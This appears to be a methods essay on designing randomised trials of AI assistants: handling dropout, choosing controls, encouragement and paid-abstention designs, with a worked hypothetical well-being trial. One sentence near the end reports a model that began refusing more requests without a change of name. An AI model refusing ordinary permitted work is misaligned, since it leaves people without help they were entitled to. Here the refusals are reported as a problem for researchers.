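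Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and that, without it, 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 10,000 people. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, 500 more people would die each year, and if it lowered the risk by 5%, 500 fewer would. Journalists and lawyers would find heartbreaking conversations in either case, while the deaths the chatbot prevented would not lead to lawsuits. No single case would show whether the chatbot had raised or lowered the overall risk.

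A count of cases also cannot show how often a harm occurs, because the count depends on publicity, on whether relatives find the chat logs and on whether a lawyer takes the case. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against estimating frequency from such reports and recommends applying the rule of three to the people studied in trials. This can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

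The name of a harm can also overstate the evidence for it. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* criticises the term "AI-induced psychosis" for implying more causality than the evidence supports. Diel and colleagues found seven articles on the subject, of which six were theoretical and one tested chatbots on simulated conversations.

In a lawsuit, a court can still require a company to hand over chat logs and internal records that researchers can't get in other ways. These may show how many other users had similar conversations. To estimate how often harm follows, researchers would also need to know what happened to those users.

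## Study designs that withstand dropout and weak controls

Once people leave a trial, researchers can only estimate how they would have answered. Researchers have much more control beforehand, when they decide whom to randomise, what the comparison group gets and how to follow up people who stop responding. These choices also determine the estimand, the effect being estimated. A design that removes one bias often changes the estimand or requires many more participants.

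### Preventing missing answers

The easiest way to reduce dropout during a trial is to screen out unreliable participants before random assignment. In a run-in, everyone who signs up spends a week or two doing what the study will later ask of them, and researchers randomise only those who do it. The Mindsurf trial in Mexico required a survey and a pledge before randomisation. It lost a third of the eligible women at that stage, but only 5% of the rest at one month. The intention-to-treat effect then applies only to people who are willing to complete surveys.

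The run-in before randomization should include the surveys but not the assistant. Suppose an assistant improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for nine people in ten and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, an average gain of 0.13. If everyone tries it during the run-in and the people it harms quit before randomization, the trial will measure an average gain of 0.2 and miss the harm.

Once participants have been assigned to a group, their pay for answering surveys should not depend on using the assistant. The Replika trial warned participants that they could lose their place if they skipped too many daily tasks, so people who gave up the chatbot had little reason to keep answering. The UK trial of personal advice raised its pay for the second survey and kept 95% of its participants.

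Surveys should also be short and ask about the main outcome first, so that people who quit halfway have already answered the main question. Short surveys sent often can still get uneven response, though. Mindsurf's weekly emoji messages took seconds to answer, yet response rates differed by 9 points between the groups, while its three longer surveys had no such gap.

Researchers can measure some outcomes from existing records, without surveying participants. Schools keep exam results, employers keep sales figures and health services keep prescription records, and these cover people who have stopped using the assistant and stopped responding to the researchers. Participants have to consent to the use of their records before assignment, and researchers still lose the sales figures of anyone who changes employer.

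Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose by less, partly because AI agents created a bottleneck in code review. A study that recorded only the code would therefore have overstated the benefit. The study has complete records, but adoption was not randomly assigned because the firms chose when to adopt.

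### Following up a random sample of people who left

Some people will drop out no matter what researchers do. In the invented trial with 1,000 people per group, 250 AI users and 100 control participants never answered the final survey, and the answers from the rest showed a false gain of 10 points. Suppose the researchers now pick 50 missing people at random from each group and try hard to reach them, with phone calls, letters and $100 for answering one question.

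If 20% of the missing AI users and half of the missing controls turn out to have improved, the totals are

AI group: 450 + 0.2 × 250 = 500 improved out of 1,000

Control group: 450 + 0.5 × 100 = 500 improved out of 1,000

and the false gain disappears. The estimand is still the intention-to-treat effect for everyone assigned, and the method needs no assumption about why people left. Each person reached stands for others whom the researchers did not try to reach, which adds some uncertainty, but not much. The margin of error would have been about 4.4 points if everyone had answered, and with 100 interviews it is about 5.1.

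This works only if the researchers reach nearly everyone they sample. If they reach 40 of the 50 people sampled in each group, they still know nothing about a fifth of the missing people, or 5% of the AI group and 2% of the control group. The worst-case bounds are then 7 points wide, compared with 35 before the follow-up. If they instead called all 350 missing people with less effort and reached half, the bounds would be more than 17 points wide.

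The answers must also be comparable. People may give more positive answers to a caller than on a web form, and someone reached a month late has had an extra month to recover. Researchers can phone a few dozen people who answered online to see how much the method changes the answers.

### Three groups, or one changed feature

A trial with a no-access group, a sham group and an assistant group estimates both the effect of access and the effect specific to the assistant. An ordinary chatbot can replace the sham if the question is whether a specialised product beats what people can already get. The trial of ChatMind used this design, but with about 50 people in each group it could not distinguish the effects of the two chatbots.

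The comparison with the sham usually determines how many participants a trial needs. Suppose an assistant improves well-being by 0.3 standard deviations compared with no access and by 0.15 compared with a sham. By the rule of 16 ÷ *d*², the first comparison needs 178 people per group and the second needs 711. The no-access group is needed only for the first comparison, so about 100 people are enough if the other two groups have 711 each. The trial then needs about 1,520 participants instead of the 2,133 required for three equal groups. With so few people in the no-access group, however, the trial can't precisely estimate how much the sham itself helps.

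Dropout will still tend to be lower in the no-access group, so researchers need the follow-up sample mainly for that comparison. Dropout is usually more balanced in the sham comparison, since both groups have a tool they might get bored with.

Researchers can also give everyone an assistant and vary one feature, as in the trial of warm and cold chatbots. Nobody has to go without an assistant, the groups look alike to participants, and people in each group have similar reasons to leave. This design estimates only the effect of that feature among people who have an assistant, so it would not show whether both versions were useless or harmful.

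A test of one feature can involve two changes at once. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a 15-minute experiment that compared an assistant that sometimes withheld its advice with one that advised on every task. People in the first group also read instructions that presented this as "selective advising", and the paper defines the treatment as the instructions and the experience together. That matches how a company would introduce such a feature, but to find out which part changed people's behaviour, the researchers would have needed another group that used the same assistant without reading those instructions.

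Varying several features at once is efficient because each participant contributes to every comparison. But testing whether one feature changes the effect of another takes about four times as many people as testing the effect of either one alone, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

### Encouraging people who could use AI anyway

Many people already have an assistant and will drop out of a trial that forbids it. An encouragement design lets everyone use one. Researchers randomly give half of the participants a nudge, such as a free subscription, a training session or reminders, and then compare the two groups as assigned. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use gives the effect of use.

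If 40% of people would use AI without the nudge and 60% with it, the estimate concerns only the 20% whom the nudge persuaded.

The cost is very large. Suppose using the assistant improves an outcome by 0.3 standard deviations. If everyone in one group used it and nobody in the other did, the trial would need 178 people per group. If the nudge raises use by only 20 points, the expected difference between the groups is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and

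people per group ≈ 16 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 4,440

which is 25 times as many, because 1 ÷ 0.2² = 25. A 10-point rise would require 100 times as many.

Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies by five any effect the nudge has of its own, such as the pleasure of a training session.

Many nudges change behaviour by far less than 20 points. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a large field experiment that gave some researchers AI-generated feedback. Among researchers who had barely used language models in their writing, a measure of how much AI contributed to their later papers averaged 0.150 with the feedback and 0.142 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but a study that used the feedback as a nudge to measure the effects of writing with AI would have a rise of only 0.8 points to work with, and would need more than 15,000 times the usual sample.

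Free access to a tool can also be a fairly weak incentive to use it. In the trial at Alibaba, Ni and colleagues found that agents with the assistant used a suggestion in only 21.5% of all chats. Average use rose during the trial, so a shorter trial would have had an even smaller difference in use between the groups.

Rewarding use to strengthen the nudge can lead people to send queries they don't need. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees' counts clustered at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. The company later lowered the target to 100, at different times in different branches. Queries then fell by 30%, with repeated or off-task queries making up about 90% of the drop, and sales staff sold 7% more.

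Fake queries would bias an encouragement design in two ways. They inflate the measured rise in use, so researchers divide by too large a number and underestimate the effect. They also waste working time, which lowers the outcome directly and violates the exclusion restriction.

### Paying users to stop

Another way to study people who already use AI is to pay some of them to stop. Economists developed this design for social media, by paying people to deactivate Facebook and comparing them with people who kept it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They write that the social media studies found that people who stopped could spend more time on offline social activities and feel better.

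Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users for people who used it at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. They randomised 625 of them to stop using AI for either 14 days or, in the control group, one day. Asking the control group to stop for a day makes the two groups' tasks and expectations more alike. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

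The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.028), and met others in person more often. Their emotional state, broader well-being and working hours did not change detectably. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

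Dropout makes the result much less certain. The final survey reached 85.9% of the people who stopped for two weeks but only 74.3% of the control group. This 11.7-point gap exceeds even the optimistic limit that the What Works Clearinghouse sets for studies with 20% overall dropout. Pay probably explains the gap. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but the two-week group earned another $80 for abstaining, while the control group earned $5.71.

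Zhao and colleagues used a model that assumes data are missing at random. A check with inverse probability weighting gave similar results but relies on the same kind of assumption. The difference in loneliness would vanish if the controls who did not answer were about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who did. Lee bounds on the final scores would run from roughly 0.35 standard deviations less lonely to 0.15 lonelier, and bounds on each person's change in loneliness would be narrower. The study is therefore suggestive evidence of a small effect. Repeating it with equal pay for both groups would be more informative than running a larger study with the same pay gap.

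The experiment also has an unusual estimand, the effect of stopping AI use for two weeks on people who have built it into their routines. This is not necessarily the reverse of the effect of starting. Zhao and colleagues argue that such experiments will become more necessary as non-users become harder to find.

The design's main weakness is that people can refuse the payment to stop using AI. Suppose half of all users would stop for $40 a week and get no benefit from AI, while the other half would refuse and gain 0.3 standard deviations from using it. The experiment would find no effect, although the average benefit across all users is 0.15 standard deviations. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. For someone earning $8,000 a month, that is more than $2,300, compared with about $170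 a month at the rate Zhao and colleagues offered. METR considers these answers weak evidence because they varied widely and relied on a language model's estimates of salaries, and because the value of AI at work goes mainly to employers. METR suggests repeating the exercise and taking away some respondents' access for a month.

Researchers can at least record who would refuse to give up a product, and at what price. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) gave respondents a list of cash offers for deactivating Instagram for a month, starting at $5, and they accepted or rejected each one. The researchers then drew one respondent in 150 and one offer from the list, and carried out that person's choice. Because any answer could become real, people had a reason to tell the truth.

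A trial with such a list can recruit people at several prices and test whether those who demand more money to stop using the assistant also lose more when they stop. If the loss rises steeply with the price, the average loss among people who accept is far smaller than the average benefit across all users. Nobody can measure the loss for people who refuse every offer.

*PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar method in reverse. Participants bid for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants they had tried, and could buy one at cost price if their bid was high enough. The bid did not affect the price, so participants had an incentive to bid honestly. If researchers drew the price at random instead, only some of the people who bid $5 would get access. Comparing them with the others who bid $5 would show the effect of access at that level of demand, and the same comparison could be made at other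 levels. This design would not ask anyone to give anything up, but it needs many people at every price.

A small study of abstention can also help researchers plan a large one. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) asked 11 frequent AI users in South Korea to go without AI for four days and write at least five diary entries a day. One participant did not follow the rules, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people were better or worse off without AI. Researchers can still use the diaries to learn which tasks people find hardest to do without AI, and therefore where they are most likely to cheat.

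### Alternatives for measuring work

Refusal undermined METR's second experiment with software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lists six options for future studies. Shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks and randomising developers keep the randomised comparison between people, while records of AI use, questionnaires and tests of models working alone give it up.

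Shorter experiments with higher pay would persuade more developers to take part and submit all their tasks. The estimate would be of AI's effect on the tasks they do in those few days. Developers could hold back a task more easily, though, since they could do it the following week. The cost also rises as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without costs $300 in one condition and $3,000 in the other.

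Fixed tasks eliminate the problem of withheld tasks, because the researchers choose the work. But the estimate applies only to that task, and developers who refuse to work without AI will still refuse. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that avoided such refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

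This is an active control, so the result measures the gain from a newer model over an older one. If a separate experiment had found that people did the same work 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, the two figures would imply a speed-up of 2.7 times over working without AI. This assumes similar people, similar tasks and a constant advantage. Someone also still has to run the comparison without AI once. The measure depends on the kind of task too. Speeding up a program usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so a small lead in results can equal several hours of work.

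Randomising developers makes refusal worse. With METR's 57 participants, this design would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.75 standard deviations between people. Of the three options, comparing a newer and an older model on fixed tasks looks the most practical for tracking progress, and a short, very well-paid experiment is the best hope for measuring the gain over no AI.

### What the guidelines and trialists ask for

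*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 requirements. Those that bear on dropout and controls include:

- Make the intention-to-treat effect the main result and report the effect of use as a check.
- Justify the choice of control, and give the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off.
- Measure AI experience, attitudes and skill before random assignment.
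- Watch dropout in each group while the trial runs, with thresholds set in advance for pausing it, and treat a difference as a possible sign of harm.
- Interview people who withdraw, and compare their reasons between groups.
- Offer the AI to the control group after the study.

These recommendations are sensible, but two details need care. The guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, except perhaps in very large trials planned in advance. This raises the required sample by about two thirds, from 16 ÷ *d*² to about 26.6 ÷ *d*² people per group. The threshold suits claims of benefit better than checks for harm. The guidelines' example of a user is someone who used the AI for more than 80% of tasks. If people below that level also benefit, the estimated effect of use will be too high, as it would have been with the 20-minute threshold in the Mindsurf trial.

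The guidelines list the handling of missing data among the things to check, but don't prescribe a method for outcomes missing not at random. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the guidelines produce better evidence.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, asked 16 people who run randomized trials what goes wrong. The interviews covered 16 studies in biological risk, software, medicine and other fields, with a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two groups of 55, can reliably detect only effects above about 0.54 standard deviations, which is larger than most of the benefits found for AI assistants.

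The trialists wanted researchers to state which existing tool the AI replaces, and to agree on standard comparison groups for common settings. They also wanted companies to guarantee that a model would stay the same for the length of a study. One had seen a model begin to refuse more requests, with no change of name, while the team was still designing its experiment. If everyone gets an update on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product.

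They also worried about contamination. One expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, because control participants can find a chatbot on their own. Their suggestions included blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and holding an amnesty at the end of the study, when people can admit to having used AI without losing their pay.

An amnesty for control participants who admit to using AI is useful, but Paskov and colleagues also report suggestions to exclude people who broke the rules. Excluding them would bias the comparison, as a per-protocol analysis does, because it removes the people keenest on AI from the control group only. Researchers should keep them in the intention-to-treat analysis and use their admissions to estimate how many of the control group used AI.

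*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that seeking enough statistical power to test hypotheses makes little sense in these studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can show why people give up or how they misuse a tool. But a description of a few users can't support a company's claim that its assistant helps, because that is a claim about the size and direction of an effect.

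### Choosing a design

| Question | Design | Bias it removes | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does offering the assistant help? | Random access against usual tools | Recovery, self-selection | Follow-up of people who leave | Can't separate content from attention |
| Does its particular content help? | No access, sham and assistant | Also attention and expectation | Several times the sample | An unconvincing sham |
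| Which feature helps or harms? | Two versions that differ in one way | Unequal dropout, novelty | Large sample for small effects | Both versions may be useless |
| Does use help people who can get AI anyway? | Random encouragement | Refusal to go without | 25 times the sample if use rises 20 points | The nudge has effects of its own |
| What does AI do to current users? | Paid abstention | Self-selection into heavy use | Payments and monitoring | Those who value AI most refuse |
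| How much faster is work with a newer model? | Fixed task, older against newer model | Withheld tasks | Paid skilled time | Says nothing about no AI |
| What did an update change? | Held-back group | Self-selection, outside events | Some users keep the old version | Both versions may do harm |
| What happens when a firm adopts AI? | Roll-out in random order | Colleagues affecting each other, if whole offices switch | Many offices | Too few offices, or managers choose the order |

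### A trial of a general assistant

Suppose researchers want to know whether a general assistant improves the well-being of adults who rarely use one. Nobody has run the following trial, but each part of it is feasible.

The estimand is the difference in average well-being after 12 weeks between people offered the assistant and people left with their usual tools. Participants are adults who use a chatbot less than once a week and answer two short surveys before assignment. The comparison includes everyone assigned, whether or not they use the assistant. A five-question scale measures well-being from 0 to 100.

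The first of three groups gets a free app with the assistant, whose version stays fixed for 12 weeks. The second gets an app with the same layout, introduction and reminders, but with an ordinary search engine that returns links and no AI text. The third gets only the surveys. Participants in all three groups may use other AI, and every survey asks whether they did. After the first week, the researchers also ask people in the two app groups how much they expect their app to help.

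If using an assistant raises well-being by 0.25 standard deviations, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the third use one, the expected difference between those groups is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Detecting that at a p-value of 0.005 takes 26.6 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 1,180 people per group, so the trial randomises 3,600 people, 1,200 to each group. Adjusting for starting scores adds some precision, which helps make up for missing answers. If a third of recruits drop out before assignment, as in Mexico, the researchers need to recruit about 5,400 people.

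Everyone gets a three-minute follow-up survey at weeks 4, 8, 12 and 26 and receives $10 for each one they complete, whether or not they use the assistant. This costs at most $144,000. At week 12, the researchers randomly pick half of the people who haven't answered and offer them $50, by phone, text and letter, to answer the five main questions. If 15% haven't answered, the researchers contact 90 people per group and pay them at most $13,500 in total. The other two groups get the assistant after week 26, but the researchers don't promise it in advance, so that the surveys-only group doesn't become a waiting list.

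**The missing-data analysis.** The researchers register these steps before recruiting anyone:

1. Count each person who answered unprompted once, and each person in the follow-up sample twice, since each stands for another whom nobody chased.
2. For people in the follow-up sample who still don't answer, use multiple imputation, separately by group, based on starting scores and earlier surveys.
3. Make the imputed scores worse in the assistant group only, step by step, until the conclusion changes. If the researchers reach 80% of the people they chase, the unknown outcomes represent 3% of each group. Those people would have to be 5 standard deviations worse off than the imputation assumes to cancel a gain of 0.15. Without the follow-up sample, with 15% unknown, 1 standard deviation would be enough.
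4. Report the worst-case bounds for the share of people with a score below 50, which would be about 6 points wide.
5. Report dropout and the reasons for it as an outcome in each group. If the gap between any two groups exceeds 5 points at week 4, pay more for answers in all three.

The secondary analysis compares the assistant with the search app. If the assistant beats the usual tools but not the search app, the researchers report that people benefited from having something new and being reminded to use it, and that they detected no additional benefit from AI. They also report the effect of use, counting anyone who used any chatbot as a user.

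**Harm.** Every group answers the same questions about loneliness, time spent with others and serious events. The researchers report the harmful end of each 95% confidence interval, and the number of people in each group whose well-being fell by 10 points or more. If the assistant had no effect on average, the interval would rule out a harm of more than about 0.08 standard deviations. If none of the 1,200 people with the assistant had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25%.

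The trial would not cover people who already use an assistant every day. Researchers could pay these people to abstain, have them complete the price list before assignment, keep total pay equal in both groups, and use the same follow-up sample.
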